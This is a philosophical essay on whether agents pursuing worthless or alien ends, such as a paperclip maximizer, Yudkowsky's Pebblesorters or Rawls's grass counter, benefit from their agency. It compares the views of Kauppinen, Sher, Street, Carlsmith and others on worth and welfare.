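Agency theories were meant to explain why different lives suit different people without ranking chess above gardening. Once they count only worthwhile ends, a critic may suspect that an end's worth fully explains why achieving it benefits the agent. If curing a disease is good for the researcher because cures are valuable, it is unclear why her planning and effort matter, and the theory seems to become a list of valuable things.

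Scanlon raises a similar complaint against theories on which welfare consists in getting what one would want if fully informed. He might strongly want to learn French if he understood how speaking it well would change his life. But speaking French would be good for him because of the pleasure and other benefits it would bring, and the fact that he would want it adds nothing.

Scanlon thinks aims are different, because nobody can pursue everything worth pursuing. A large part of a rational creature's life consists in selecting which worthwhile ends to pursue, and success in those ends matters to her. If a woman could have become a cellist or a surgeon and chose surgery, a successful operation makes her life better in a way that someone else's fine cello recital does not. Both are worthwhile, so worth alone cannot explain the difference. Scanlon also describes a misanthrope to whom other people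 are devoted. The misanthrope may get plenty of help, but he doesn't get the good of friendship, because friendship is not one of his aims.

In the numerical example, the gate and the scale both require agency as well as worth. Someone who did nothing towards the cure has an agency score of 0, so she gets no benefit from it as an agent, however valuable it is. A gate also preserves much of the promised neutrality because it doesn't rank the ends that pass, so chess can still suit one person and gardening another. But the theory can no longer explain welfare without judgements about worth, and anyone who adopts it has to say how to make those judgements about ends that humans do not share.

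It is harder to explain why the worth of an end should matter to the agent, and not just to everyone else. Ridge suggests an answer in his criticism of Bradford. On her theory, only an excellent exercise of the will is valuable, and Ridge thinks straining towards something worthless is not an excellent exercise of the will. Bradford could reply that excellence here means intensity, as it does in a weightlifter's use of his muscles, so Ridge's suggestion needs further support.

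Scanlon answers that people adopt aims because of considerations that they take to make those aims worthwhile. If a woman devotes her life to proving that her family descends from Charlemagne, and then realizes that such descent would not matter, she will regard her project as a mistake by her own standards. It was one even before she realized this. This account convincingly explains why worth matters to human beings, but it does not obviously extend to the paperclip maximizer, which never thought that paperclips were worthwhile and so has made no mistake that it could discover.

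## Finding the standard for ends in agency itself

A maximizer that never thought paperclips worthwhile has broken no standard of its own, but it may have broken one that comes with reasoning and applies to anything that works out what to do. If so, choosing ends worth pursuing is part of reasoning well, and a theory of welfare doesn't need to add a separate condition on ends. The philosophers George Sher and Antti Kauppinen have both developed this idea as a form of perfectionism.

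### The aims built into reason

In his 1997 book *Beyond Neutrality*, Sher argued that many fundamental human capacities are directed towards particular goals. A person who wonders or guesses is trying to find out what is true. A person who deliberates about what to do, whatever the subject, is trying to base her decision on her weightiest combination of reasons. Sher thought that exercising such a capacity is valuable in itself only when it reaches its goal.

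In *Telic Perfectionism and the Badness of Pain*, Kauppinen (2023) uses "formal aims" for the goals an agent has simply because she is using a capacity, in addition to whatever she personally wants. Telic perfectionism holds that an agent flourishes by realizing the formal aims of the capacities that define who she is.

Kauppinen (2022), in *Epistemic Welfare Bads and Other Failures of Reason*, describes a father who wonders whether to buy his son a dog for his birthday. The father's personal goal is only to settle the question. But he would not be reasoning about it unless he were also trying to get the answer right, and to get it right by weighing the considerations properly, not by luck. From this Kauppinen draws three conditions for success in practical reason:

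- The end is valuable enough to warrant what the agent invests in it.
- The agent pursues it competently, with efficient means that do not undermine her other pursuits.
- The end comes about, partly through her competence.

Someone who bases a decision on the best reasons and then fails through bad luck meets Sher's standard but not Kauppinen's. Kauppinen imagines two people who reason equally well about how to make a room-temperature superconductor, one of whom fails only because the available materials contain impurities. He thinks the one who succeeds fares better, so von Kriegstein's complaint that perfectionism neglects success doesn't apply to Kauppinen's theory.

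Kauppinen also has to explain why meeting reason's standard is good for the agent. He agrees with desire theorists that what is good for someone must suit her, but he thinks how her capacities work is more central to who she is than the desires she ends up with. If a cult manipulates a recruit into valuing obedience, obeying does not suit the recruit, because the cult bypassed his reason. This argument does not depend on human nature, so the theory could in principle cover a machine that reasons.

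Reason may still aim at what is good rather than at what is good for the reasoner. Tenenbaum, in *Good and Good For*, treats what is good as the more basic notion. He imagines Teresa, who gave up a brilliant music career to help the poor. She has just rescued a group of children from a cave, and she has many broken bones and no medical treatment. It would be absurd for a friend to tell her that things could hardly be going better for her. By contrast, Matty murders her rich husband, frames another man and enjoys a tropical paradise and a successful legal career, and people would naturally say that she has done well for herself.

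Kauppinen can account for Teresa's case, because he counts pain as bad for her even while her agency succeeds. Matty's case is harder for him. He can say that her life is pleasant but that her crime was a failure of reason and therefore bad for her in one respect. Many people would agree that she acted badly, but not that this made her any worse off.

### How badly the optimizer fails

A paperclip maximizer plans competently and makes plenty of paperclips, so it fails Kauppinen's standard mainly because of its end. In the 2022 paper, Kauppinen ranks nine ways a pursuit can fall short of full success, from least bad to worst. He assumes that anyone who pursues a valuable enough goal does so for good reasons.

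| Rank | Goal | Pursuit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | Valuable enough | Competent | Succeeds through competence |
| 1 | Valuable enough | Competent | Succeeds by luck |
| 2 | Valuable enough | Competent | Fails |
| 3 | Valuable enough | Incompetent | Succeeds by luck |
| 4 | Not valuable enough | Competent | Succeeds through competence |
| 5 | Not valuable enough | Competent | Succeeds by luck |
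| 6 | Valuable enough | Incompetent | Fails |
| 7 | Not valuable enough | Competent | Fails |
| 8 | Not valuable enough | Incompetent | Succeeds by luck |
| 9 | Not valuable enough | Incompetent | Fails |

In Kauppinen's ranking, a successful paperclip maximizer comes fourth, or seventh if only making the greatest possible number of paperclips counts as success. A doctor who finds a cure by mixing chemicals at random comes third, ahead of an optimizer that plans flawlessly for centuries, because Kauppinen thinks an agent's goals reveal more about who she is than her methods do.

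Part of this ranking is hard to reconcile with his principle that reaching a goal adds value only when the goal is worthwhile. On that principle, an optimizer that succeeds by luck should be no better off than an equally competent one that fails, yet he ranks them fifth and seventh. Either success at a pointless goal has some value, as Keller thinks, or some of these ranks should be tied.

The ranking also matters when comparing the optimizer with a copy that bungles the same project. The copy does worse, but this does not show that the optimizer benefits from its skill. For Kauppinen, a pursuit is bad for someone if, leaving its consequences aside, she would have been better off never starting it. He thinks this is so when she has no sufficient reason for either her end or her means. The bungler has no sufficient reason for either, but the optimizer has good reasons for its means. So the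 bungler's work may harm it while the optimizer's work does it neither good nor harm.

Kauppinen's condition on ends sets a minimum worth that rises with the investment. Bending a paperclip into the shape of a swan during a dull meeting might meet it, but devoting centuries to paperclips would not. This makes it harder for an optimizer to get credit for an enormous plan with a nearly worthless end than it would be under a fixed minimum. But if investment means giving up better things, an optimizer that could never do anything else invests almost nothing, so an end with only a little worth might be enough.

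Kauppinen applies the same standard to mountaineers, whom Hurka and Bradford use as evidence that difficulty is good whatever end it serves. He asks whether reaching the top of Everest would be good for a climber who was not at all pleased to get there and would not have minded failing. He suspects that people who say yes are responding to the beauty of a skilful climb, which is itself worth producing. An ugly, joyless climb would do the climber no good, however difficult it was. The optimizer's factories might be beautiful too, but the optimizer does not set out to make anything beautiful.

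A conscious optimizer could still do well in another way. Kauppinen thinks that the capacity to feel good or bad also helps define who people are, and that it has its own aim, as pain aims at its own removal. So an optimizer that delights in paperclips is doing well as a being with feelings. But he thinks feeling good for bad reasons is a mixed blessing, because emotions also respond to reasons. If another trillion paperclips are nothing to rejoice about, the optimizer does well by feeling joy but also fails to respond correctly to reasons. Kauppinen offers no method for weighing the two.

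### Thin and thick accounts of reason

The verdict on the maximizer depends on what practical reason is. On a thin account, an agent uses it well if its ends are consistent and its means are efficient. The maximizer does very well by this standard, since a single ultimate end cannot conflict with itself. On a thick account, using practical reason well also requires responding to what is worth doing, which the maximizer does not do.

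Sher's formula is compatible with either account. *Subjectivism and moral authority* uses a paperclip maximizer as a toy model of the view that what one should do ultimately depends on what one cares about. On that view, the maximizer's reasons all come from what it cares about, so its weightiest reasons all favour paperclips and it deliberates superbly.

The example of the father and the dog does not settle the question either. He is trying to get the answer right, but he considers only things he already cares about, such as his son's happiness and the family's other commitments. The maximizer also tries to get the answer right when it considers whether to buy a furnace. To support the thick account, the example would have to show that the father is answerable to something beyond his own concerns.

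Kauppinen's best argument for this compares people with other animals. Instinct determines what most animals pursue and how, whereas people have to decide both for themselves. Suppose a woman wonders whether to go on counting blades of grass. Her desire to continue does not settle the question, because she is asking whether to act on that desire. So she seems to be looking for something that could show that her desire is mistaken.

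A defender of the thin account can say that the grass counter is consulting her other concerns. She may want to see her friends, or to look back on her life without regret, and counting grass may be getting in the way. If she had no other concerns, she would have nothing to wonder about.

The thick account supports the objector's verdict only if some ends are worth more than others regardless of what anyone cares about. Agency may require that ends be worth pursuing, but it does not determine which ends are. Kauppinen therefore needs judgements about worth just as much as Raz and Scanlon do. He adds an explanation of why the worth of an end should matter to the agent's own welfare.

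### Street's eccentrics

Sharon Street denies that there are such facts about worth. On her view, which she calls Humean constructivism, what an agent has reason to do depends on what follows from the values the agent already holds, and reasoning about what to do does not by itself commit the agent to any particular values. Hopster (2017) builds on this view in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*.

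Street supports this with characters she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, whose values are bizarre but perfectly consistent and who make no mistakes of fact or logic. They include Rawls's grass counter and a Caligula who cares above all about torturing people. If some things are worth pursuing regardless of what anyone cares about, these characters are mistaken about what matters, but Street sees nothing in their beliefs or reasoning that could reveal the mistake. The capable optimizer would also fit her description.

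Street compares her opponents, the realists, to someone who insists that she has won the New York Lottery when all she knows is that she bought a ticket. Realists believe that there are countless consistent systems of values and that nearly all of them are false. Natural causes could have given human beings any of them. So on their own view, Street argues, realists should expect their values to be as mistaken as the grass counter's.

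Realists have a good reply to the lottery comparison. Every ticket has the same chance of winning, but nobody has shown that every system of values is equally likely to be true. A person can consistently think that pain is far more likely to be bad than good. Derek Parfit added that Street asks for something impossible, just as it would be impossible to prove that a clock was right without assuming anything about the time, even if it was right. *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* (Berker 2014) argues that even if evolution has greatly influenced people's values, this mostly leaves open what makes those values correct.

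Bruckner agrees with Street that we should imagine eccentrics in full detail, which Street thinks makes them seem less irrational. Her example adapts Parfit's character who cares about pain except when it will happen on a Tuesday. In her version the man, Indy, becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, rather like a monk who walks calmly over hot coals. His indifference then looks quite sensible.

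*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies that Indy is sensible only because he does not really suffer on Tuesdays. To test indifference to Tuesdays as such, it has him choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering next Tuesday, when a machine will make him believe it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as ever.

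A similar test would stop a defender from making the optimizer sensible by giving it a love of shiny metal. The optimizer would choose between a small heap of paperclips that it will admire forever and a larger heap that it will never see or remember making. A lover of shiny metal would take the small heap, while a true maximizer would take the large one. But the verdict is less clear than in Indy's case. Indy ignores his own agony, which nearly everyone thinks matters. It is harder to say what the maximizer ignores, unless one already believes that some ends are more worthwhile than its own.

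Realists can also appeal to common sense, since people who think torture for fun is wrong usually think so whatever the torturer values. Hopster doubts that people treat all moral questions this way. In a study by Wright and colleagues, most participants classed the permissibility of early abortion as a moral issue, but they treated it as having an objectively correct answer in only 15 per cent of cases. For robbing a bank to pay for a holiday, the figure was between 60 and 85 per cent. Although this research was about morality and not pointless hobbies, it suggests that an objector cannot assume people regard the worthlessness of paperclips as an objective fact just because they regard the wrongness of torture as one.

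Even if there are facts about worth, they may not guide the maximizer. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, imagines two communities that use different terms to guide action. One community's term applies to killing one person to save five, and the other's applies to letting the five die. Both communities could know everything about both terms and still disagree about what to do. Similarly, a maximizer might agree that paperclips have no worth but keep making them because it is guided by paperclip-worth instead. To call this a failure of reason, Kauppinen needs reason to aim at worth rather than at some rival standard, and realism alone does not establish that it does.

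### Misusing reason or lacking it

Kauppinen distinguishes failing at reason from not using it. If it would be good for someone to build a dam and she never tries, she misses out on something good, but she has not failed in a pursuit. The maximizer does use reason to plan, so whether it fails at reason depends on whether judging ends belongs to the capacity it is using.

The case is clearest for the human paperclip maker, the brilliant woman who devotes fifty years to the work. She can ask whether paperclips are worth her time, and she asks such questions about other things, such as whom to marry. On the thick account, she uses this capacity badly, and this makes her life worse than it could have been.

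A maximizer that cannot respond to worth at all does not respond to it badly, just as someone who has never learned chess does not play it badly. It might still know exactly what people consider worthwhile and use that knowledge to sell them paperclips, but it could not pursue something because it is worthwhile. Kauppinen himself distinguishes rational capacities from intelligence.

He also allows that different goods suit different beings. Small children have only begun to develop reason, so what is good in itself for a child differs from what is good in itself for an adult. The maximizer falls between an animal governed by instinct and an adult human, because its end is as fixed as an instinct but it works out its own means. If planning is the capacity that defines it, the aim built into that capacity may be only to realize, competently, whatever end it has. By this standard the maximizer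 succeeds and flourishes as the kind of agent it is.

Other perfectionists have left room for this result. Prinzing argues in *Explanatory perfectionism* that perfectionism is best understood as explaining why other theories of welfare are true, when they are. A defender of Keller, for example, could say that achieving goals is good for people because it fulfils their nature as active agents. The maximizer's nature would then support a content-neutral theory. *Prudential Perfectionism* proposes that a person's good depends on what it is to flourish as a valuer rather than as a human being. Whether the maximizer counts as a valuer depends on disputed claims, such as Raibley's view that valuing involves emotion.

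Drawing on Kauppinen's remarks about manipulation, one could object that the maximizer's designers gave it its end without consulting it, much as the cult gave the recruit his. But manipulation makes a desire alien by bypassing someone's capacity to judge it, and this maximizer never had that capacity.

A stronger objection is that, on this view, removing a capacity could turn a failing life into a flourishing one. Suppose a surgeon destroys the human paperclip maker's ability to judge ends and leaves everything else intact. If the thick standard no longer applies to her, her work is no longer a failure of reason after the operation, but it is hard to believe that the operation has made her better off.

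A perfectionist can answer that flourishing as a certain kind of being is not the same as having a high level of welfare. A cat can thrive as a cat and still have less welfare than a moderately successful person. The surgeon made it easier for the woman to do well by the standard that applies to her, but took away the better life she might have had. This answer is reasonable, but it does not show that the maximizer's welfare is low. The maximizer lacks one human capacity and far exceeds every human being in another, and a theory that applies a different standard to each kind of agent needs a further principle to compare welfare across kinds.

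### Fitting the theory to the verdict

Telic perfectionism gives the expected verdict on the human paperclip maker, and its supporters might count that in its favour. Von Kriegstein thinks perfectionists are not entitled to this kind of support if their account of human capacities does not rely on judgements about value. He says recent defenders of such views rarely argue directly for the central principle, that exercising those capacities is good for people. They rely instead on how well it seems to explain familiar goods.

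He replies that the theory yields a plausible list of goods only because its defenders keep adjusting it. When it seems to imply that some worthless capacity is good, they revise their account of which capacities are central. When it seems to leave out success, they add that capacities have goals. Someone already convinced of the principle may reasonably revise the details this way, but anyone still undecided should not be impressed when the theory matches the judgements used to shape it. Sher recognized a similar danger, saying that his argument would be circular if he held both that an activity is valuable because it exercises a fundamental capacity and that the capacity is fundamental because exercising it is valuable.

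Von Kriegstein still suspects Sher of adjusting his view to get the right result, because Sher introduces the goals of capacities partly to avoid the absurd implication that virtually all lives are good. But he accepts Sher's case that theoretical reason aims at truth, since it is almost impossible to wonder about something without caring whether it is true. He is less satisfied with Bradford's claim that practical reason aims at achievement, because he thinks Bradford doesn't show why it does.

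Kauppinen does not fit the target exactly. His account of practical reason mentions valuable ends from the start, so he never promises to explain value without relying on judgements about value. He argues for that account by describing what people do when they deliberate, and this argument does not depend on a list of goods. He says that flourishing is realizing reason's aim, not that a successful person exercises her reason better than an equally competent person who fails. Von Kriegstein's two university applicants, who used their abilities equally well, are therefore no counterexample.

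In his 2022 paper, Kauppinen says that the fit between theory and intuition should increase confidence in both, and he complains that without a unified explanation philosophers must rely on "a jumble of intuitions". But intuitions also shape some details of his theory. For example, he compares a scientist who does careful physics with faulty instruments and reaches a false conclusion with someone who watches children play football and, by a bizarre chain of associations, comes to understand chess deeply. He concludes that the scientist fared worse because an outsider would sympathize with the scientist more. That may be right, but because he relies on intuition to reach this answer, it doesn't count as a successful prediction of the theory.

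The charge matters most for the step from trying to get the answer right to choosing an end with real worth. If Kauppinen took this step only because the grass counter seems to do badly, his theory could not support the objection from pointless lives, because it would already contain the objection's conclusion. For human beings, there is some independent evidence for the step. People do ask whether their projects are worthwhile, and some give up projects they decide are not, as Scanlon's woman would if she realized that being descended from Charlemagne did not matter. We have no such evidence in the case of a maximizer that never asks whether paperclips are worth making. Extending the thick standard to the maximizer would require a separate argument that anything able to plan is also answerable for its ends, and neither Sher's account of deliberation nor Kauppinen's example of the father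 provides one.

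## Telling alien ends from worthless ones

Even if every agent that can plan is answerable for its ends, the paperclip maximizer fails only if paperclips are not worth making. Humans agree that they are not, but they might say the same about the work of the magnetic artists, which may be as good as music. A philosopher who requires ends to be worthwhile therefore needs a way to tell alien ends from worthless ones that does more than record what humans happen to care about.

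### The Pebblesorters

*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, a story by the American AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), illustrates this difficulty with a species whose passion is building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. Its members think the only good reason to eat, mate or work is to sort more pebbles. They approve of heaps of 23 or 29 and find heaps of 8 absurd, but they cannot say why. Three thousand years ago a leader named Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, and over the following centuries the best-educated sorters came to feel that he was wrong. Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19.

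Yudkowsky never states the rule, and one reader noticed it only when another mentioned it. A heap is correct if it has a prime number of pebbles, so it can't be divided into smaller equal heaps of more than one pebble. Heaps of 91 (7 × 13) and 1,957 (19 × 103) are therefore incorrect.

The story's main target is the belief that a sufficiently clever artificial intelligence would come to share its makers' values. The Pebblesorters are sure that a superintelligence would immediately see that a heap of 8 is incorrect. But they also judge other creatures by their heaps. Their nearest relatives, the Pebpanzees, build heaps of 2 or 3 and sometimes 9, which the Pebblesorters consider stupid, while fish build none. A commenter writing as a Pebblesorter calls the fish layabouts.

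By the Pebblesorters' standard, human beings are intelligent but pursue almost nothing worthwhile. A violinist practises for forty years and leaves no heap behind. A surgeon's work has some point, since healthy creatures can sort pebbles, but her patients go home and play cards. A number theorist would puzzle the Pebblesorters most. She knows more than their greatest philosophers about which heaps are correct, yet she can walk past a heap of 91, which is incorrect because 91 is not prime, without wanting to scatter it.

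She and the Pebblesorters agree that 91 is not prime. This is true whatever anyone cares about, and the Pebblesorters sensed it long before they could explain it, so intuitions with an accidental origin can still be accurate. But she can deny that primeness matters without making an arithmetical mistake. Similarly, it may be a plain fact that a symphony is intricate and that grass-counting is monotonous, but a defender of human goods has to make a further claim to conclude that the symphony is more worthwhile.

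The Pebblesorters also point out that as civilizations become richer and better educated, they come to agree about heaps their ancestors disputed. This agreement is good evidence that the Pebblesorters share a standard, but weak evidence that a violinist is missing anything. Human agreement that counting grass is pointless is open to the same doubt.

### Living beside agents with strange ends

People may have to decide how to treat such agents before they can settle whose ends are worthwhile. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who mainly want to spend their money on paperclips, which they store in gardens and warehouses. A liberal society already tolerates people who collect stamps or watch trashy television in a drunken haze, and Carlsmith sees no reason to treat the sect differently.

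He extends this tolerance to aliens. He thinks a human being who woke up in a civilization of peaceful paperclip makers, with no suffering and very little happiness, would probably be right to leave them mostly alone and not convert their factories to something more fun. He would also help such agents, on their own terms, in ways that take few resources. He would not tolerate sadists who wanted to use their backyards as torture chambers, because their ends are evil and not merely meaningless.

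Carlsmith thinks some harmless ends are better than others. If the sect grew lawfully until it controlled most of the reachable universe and turned nearly all of it into paperclips, he would regard this as a catastrophic waste, even if everyone else kept their rights and a very large garden. His tolerance therefore only postpones the question of which ends are worthwhile until there is no longer plenty for everybody. When two groups want the same galaxy, it matters whether one of them would waste it.

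His essay is about how to treat agents, not what is good for them. Still, helping paperclip makers on their own terms is easiest to understand if paperclips do them some good. Someone who thinks paperclips do them no good would have to explain the help as respect for their choices, as when we help a friend move for a job the friend will hate.

In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai urged caution about giving resources to AIs with different values, because our descendants might work out the correct moral theory only to find that most of the universe belongs to agents who ignore it. Carlsmith replied that the same argument would allow a few programmers to keep power from the rest of humanity until they had finished thinking. Another commenter asked why humans would be more likely than other minds to find the correct theory. Wei Dai answered that humans have a record of philosophical progress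 and AIs do not. A Pebblesorter could also claim a record of progress, citing what its species has learned about heaps of 91 pebbles.

In discussing whether only conscious beings deserve respect, Carlsmith imagines aliens who conclude that humans are not "schmonscious" because they lack some particular mental structure. If we would object to being judged that way, he suggests, we should hesitate to judge others by our own unclear concept of consciousness. We can apply the same check to a proposed test of which ends have worth by asking what would happen if Pebblesorters used it to judge humans.

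### A loaded example

Slimepriestess, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, objected that he treats "literally making paperclips" and having harmless values that humans cannot understand as the same thing. Paperclips, like tyres or bank statements, are a sort of opposite of art, so the example makes alien values look worthless from the start. Real alien values would more probably resemble an unfamiliar kind of music. Mozart might have heard modern electronic music as noise and still recognized its maker as a fellow musician.

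Others have made similar complaints. In the comments on Nate Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a view he thinks critics such as the economist Robin Hanson would recognize as theirs. On this view, imagining a universe full of paperclips weakens the intuition that people should respect the minds they build, but only because the example assumes those minds will produce something sterile and uninteresting. Carlsmith calls the example an unfortunate cartoon.

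The complaint is fair against anyone who argues that because paperclips are worthless, alien ends probably are too. It is weaker against the objection from pointless lives, which requires only one skilled agent whose end really is worthless, and that can be stipulated. But if "paperclip" just stands for something worthless, the example cannot help anyone recognize worthlessness in an unfamiliar case.

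Slimepriestess also imagines paperclip makers for whom each clip is unique and commemorates some moment or idea in their lives. This makes them far more sympathetic, but it also gives them a new end, preserving memories. Carlsmith's sect may seem sympathetic for a similar reason. Another commenter noticed that he had pictured its members with favourite brands, rival factions, heroes and friends. Readers may be approving of those things rather than the paperclips.

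### Variety and depth

Slimepriestess thinks that value is closely linked to complexity and novelty. This suggests testing an end by its formal features, such as how varied it is and how deeply its parts connect. The test has to apply to the end itself and not only to the agent's plan for achieving it, because a paperclip maximizer could have a very complex plan for making a trillion identical paperclips, which have no variety.

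But worthless variety is cheap. Suppose the maximizer wants paperclips of which no two are alike. If each clip has ten bends, and each bend can take any of a hundred angles, the number of designs is:

100^10 = 10^20

A paperclip maker that varied its designs could make a trillion clips a year for a hundred million years without repeating itself. Few people who thought identical clips worthless would change their minds because of this variety. Requiring depth as well as variety would not help much. Prime numbers are among the deepest subjects in mathematics, but building a heap of 103 pebbles is not worthwhile just because 103 is prime.

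The test also excludes some worthwhile aims. A doctor who wants nobody to have malaria has a perfectly uniform aim, and so does someone who nurses a friend through a long illness solely to keep him alive.

The test also depends on who applies it. Heaps of 101 and 103 pebbles look nearly the same to a human, but a Pebblesorter might find them as different as we find two symphonies, and might think all symphonies are alike because none contains pebbles. Hurka admits that nature does not settle which goals are of the same kind, and that applies here too. Even the preference for variety may be a human trait, which a creature that never got bored might not share.

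### Making sense to others

Anscombe held that anyone who wants a thing must see some real form of good in it, and Bruckner requires a person to be able to show others what she sees in it. A test of worth based on these ideas would be whether the agent could make the point of its end intelligible.

Whether an agent passes the test depends on who is listening. If the listeners are human, the magnetic artist may fail even if nothing is wrong with the art. If they are members of the agent's own kind, the artist passes, but so does the paperclip maximizer, because a second maximizer would immediately see the point of paperclips.

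Lenman's reply to Anscombe shows why human listeners are a poor choice. He accepts that people usually want things for features that others recognize as desirable, but he says nothing in her argument shows that these features give rise to people's stable habits of wanting and liking rather than result from them. If people call a feature desirable because humans tend to want things that have it, then asking whether an end has such features amounts to asking whether it suits human tastes.

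Perhaps a patient listener could learn to tell alien ends from worthless ones, but understanding what an agent wants may not be enough. A reader of Yudkowsky's story about the Pebblesorters who discovers that correct heaps contain a prime number of pebbles can see why a heap of 91 is incorrect. This explains what the Pebblesorters want but not why anyone would want it, and most readers remain as indifferent to heaps as before.

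The test may also be too strict for human beings. Jennifer Frey reports in *Action, Practical Knowledge, and the Good* (2016) that many critics of Anscombe think people quite commonly act intentionally without seeing anything good in what they do. If the critics are right, many ordinary pursuits would fail the test, though some, such as a habit of walking by the river, may well be worthwhile.

### Worth for a kind of agent

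An end might instead be worthwhile for one kind of agent and not for another. The comments on the blog post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), which discusses Street's constructivism, suggest such a view. On this view, natural selection could have given a species different basic judgements about what matters, but the judgements it has give its members reasons that bind them all. Heaps could then be worthwhile for Pebblesorters and music for humans, and neither species would have to call the other deluded.

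Plants seem to support the idea that what is good for a thing can depend on its kind. Lenman discusses the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of the kudzu vine, which is so invasive that no sensible person would want a healthy one. Yet everybody can tell a healthy vine from a withered one, so what is good for the vine seems not to depend on what people want. By contrast, a lawnmower is in good condition when it is the way people typically want lawnmowers to be.

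A paperclip maximizer is like the vine if nobody wants it to thrive, and like the lawnmower if somebody built it to make paperclips. Either way, it is in good condition when it makes paperclips well, so by this test making paperclips is worthwhile for it. The test implies that the characteristic end of a whole kind can never be worthless, which removes the contrast between alien and worthless ends that the test was supposed to explain.

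Judging a person's ends by what his species generally cares about also makes his welfare depend on how many others are like him. Rawls's grass counter fails this test because human beings generally care about other things. But suppose that thousands of people with his nature settled an island, had children like themselves and eventually became a separate species. Counting grass would then be worthwhile for each of them. It is hard to believe that the same man, counting the same lawns with the same feelings, would fare better because more people shared his nature.

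A commenter on the blog post worries about aliens that hunt humans for sport. A defender of the test can reply that the hunting may be worthwhile for the aliens and still be wrong. This keeps the theory consistent, but "worthwhile" then means little more than "what this kind of agent cares about".

### An open list of goods

An objective list theorist can avoid this relativism by holding that some goods are good for anyone who can have them, even if no human can. Hooker's list contains only things that humans can enjoy, but an objective list need not stop there. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, Soares hopes that humans will meet aliens who challenge their ideas of what is good, to the benefit of both. He also fears that badly designed machines will turn the universe into a "valueless wasteland". A list that includes goods beyond human reach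 allows that the aliens' ends could be good while the machines' ends could be worthless.

Our list of goods may well be incomplete, but knowing this doesn't help us tell alien ends from worthless ones. Any strange end might be one of the missing goods, even a universe full of paperclips. We would naturally extend the list by adding whatever resembles the goods already on it, and those are human goods. A Pebblesorter, who values prime-numbered heaps of pebbles, might in the same way add music if every bar had a prime number of notes.

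Soares's exchange with Christiano shows how easily this happens. Soares says he might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but would rather spend it satisfying them in a way that eventually led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship. Friendship may be as good for fish as he thinks, but a Pebblesorter would likewise spend the money teaching them to build heaps. Christiano's rule is to try a different kind of help if creatures dislike the help they are getting. This protects the fish, but it relies on what they want rather than on what is worthwhile.

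If the list may be incomplete, a small chance that paperclips have worth also matters as much as a small amount of worth. Suppose a theorist multiplies an agent's score by the worth of its end. She is 99 per cent sure that paperclips are worthless, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that they are as worthwhile as a cure for a disease. She should then expect the optimizer to benefit as much as if paperclips certainly had a worth of 0.01, which was enough to put it far ahead of the medical researcher. To expect the researcher to benefit more, she would have to be over 99.8 per cent sure that paperclips are worthless. Few people could honestly claim to be that sure about the ends of an alien they had just met.

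### Five cases

The table applies the main positions to five agents. It covers only the benefit they get from their agency, not from pleasure or company, and assumes that each agent succeeds.

| Agent | Keller's Unrestricted View | Hurka's complexity view | Worthwhile-ends condition | Telic perfectionism with a thick account of reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass counter | Benefits, because he reaches his goal | Benefits very little, because his steps are all alike | Does not benefit, because the totals are worthless | Fails, because counting does not warrant a lifetime |
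| Chess player | Benefits, because she wins | Benefits greatly, because winning takes varied and connected steps | Benefits, because play or beauty makes the activity worthwhile | Benefits, if chess warrants the time she gives it |
| Paperclip maximizer | Benefits from whatever it achieves | Benefits enormously, because its plans are so complex | Benefits little or not at all, because paperclips have little or no worth | Fails, if the thick standard applies to it |
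| Pebblesorter | Benefits from each correct heap | Benefits more from large heaps, which are hard to get right | Unclear, because it depends on whether correct heaps have worth | Unclear for the same reason |
| Alien artist | Benefits, because the work comes out as intended | Benefits greatly if the work is complex | Benefits if the art is good, which human beings cannot judge | Benefits if the art is good enough to warrant the effort |

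To apply Keller's or Hurka's view, we need to know what an agent's end is, but not what it is worth. Biko's followers built heaps of 91 because they wanted correct heaps, so on Keller's view they failed, though they died without finding out. If they had simply wanted heaps of 91, they would have succeeded.

The last two columns give firm verdicts on the grass counter and the chess player, whose activities people know well. The thick standard of reason applies more easily to the Pebblesorters than to the maximizer, because the Pebblesorters deliberate. Some of their philosophers, whom Yudkowsky calls Heap Relativists, even deny that anything makes a heap of 91 really incorrect. Someone who can doubt that a heap is incorrect could presumably also ask whether heaps are worth building. But the theory gives a verdict only if that question has a correct answer.

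### Pairs that no test separates

The tests distinguish the chess player from the grass counter because chess is more varied, its players can explain what they love about it, and it is closer to what human beings generally care about. But no test separates the Pebblesorter from the alien artist. Both may pursue ends with plenty of variety and depth, and both can show the point of what they do to their own kind but not to an ordinary human being. If worth is relative to kinds, both ends are worthwhile. An open list might include either end, both or neither.

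The Pebblesorters' end also can't be distinguished from that of a maximizer whose paperclips are all different, provided their shapes follow a mathematical pattern as rich as the primes. People can understand exactly what each wants without seeing why anyone would want it. Most readers will still prefer the Pebblesorters, who argue, change their minds and feel some regret as they scatter Biko's original heap of 91 different gemstones. But knowledge, company and beauty are already human goods. If the maximizer had them too, or if the Pebblesorters built their heaps alone and in silence, it would be much harder to say why one life was better than the other.

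The last pair is the magnetic artist and a neighbour who obsessively repeats one worthless pattern in the same field. Humans with good instruments could measure the patterns and still be unable to tell which of the two was wasting its life. Other magnetic beings might know at once, as a musician can tell a composer from someone banging on a piano. Their opinion would be the best available evidence of which patterns are good of their kind, but they would not know whether any such pattern is worth a life. The Pebblesorters were in the same position, since they eventually judged heaps of 91 correctly but never found out whether heaps matter.
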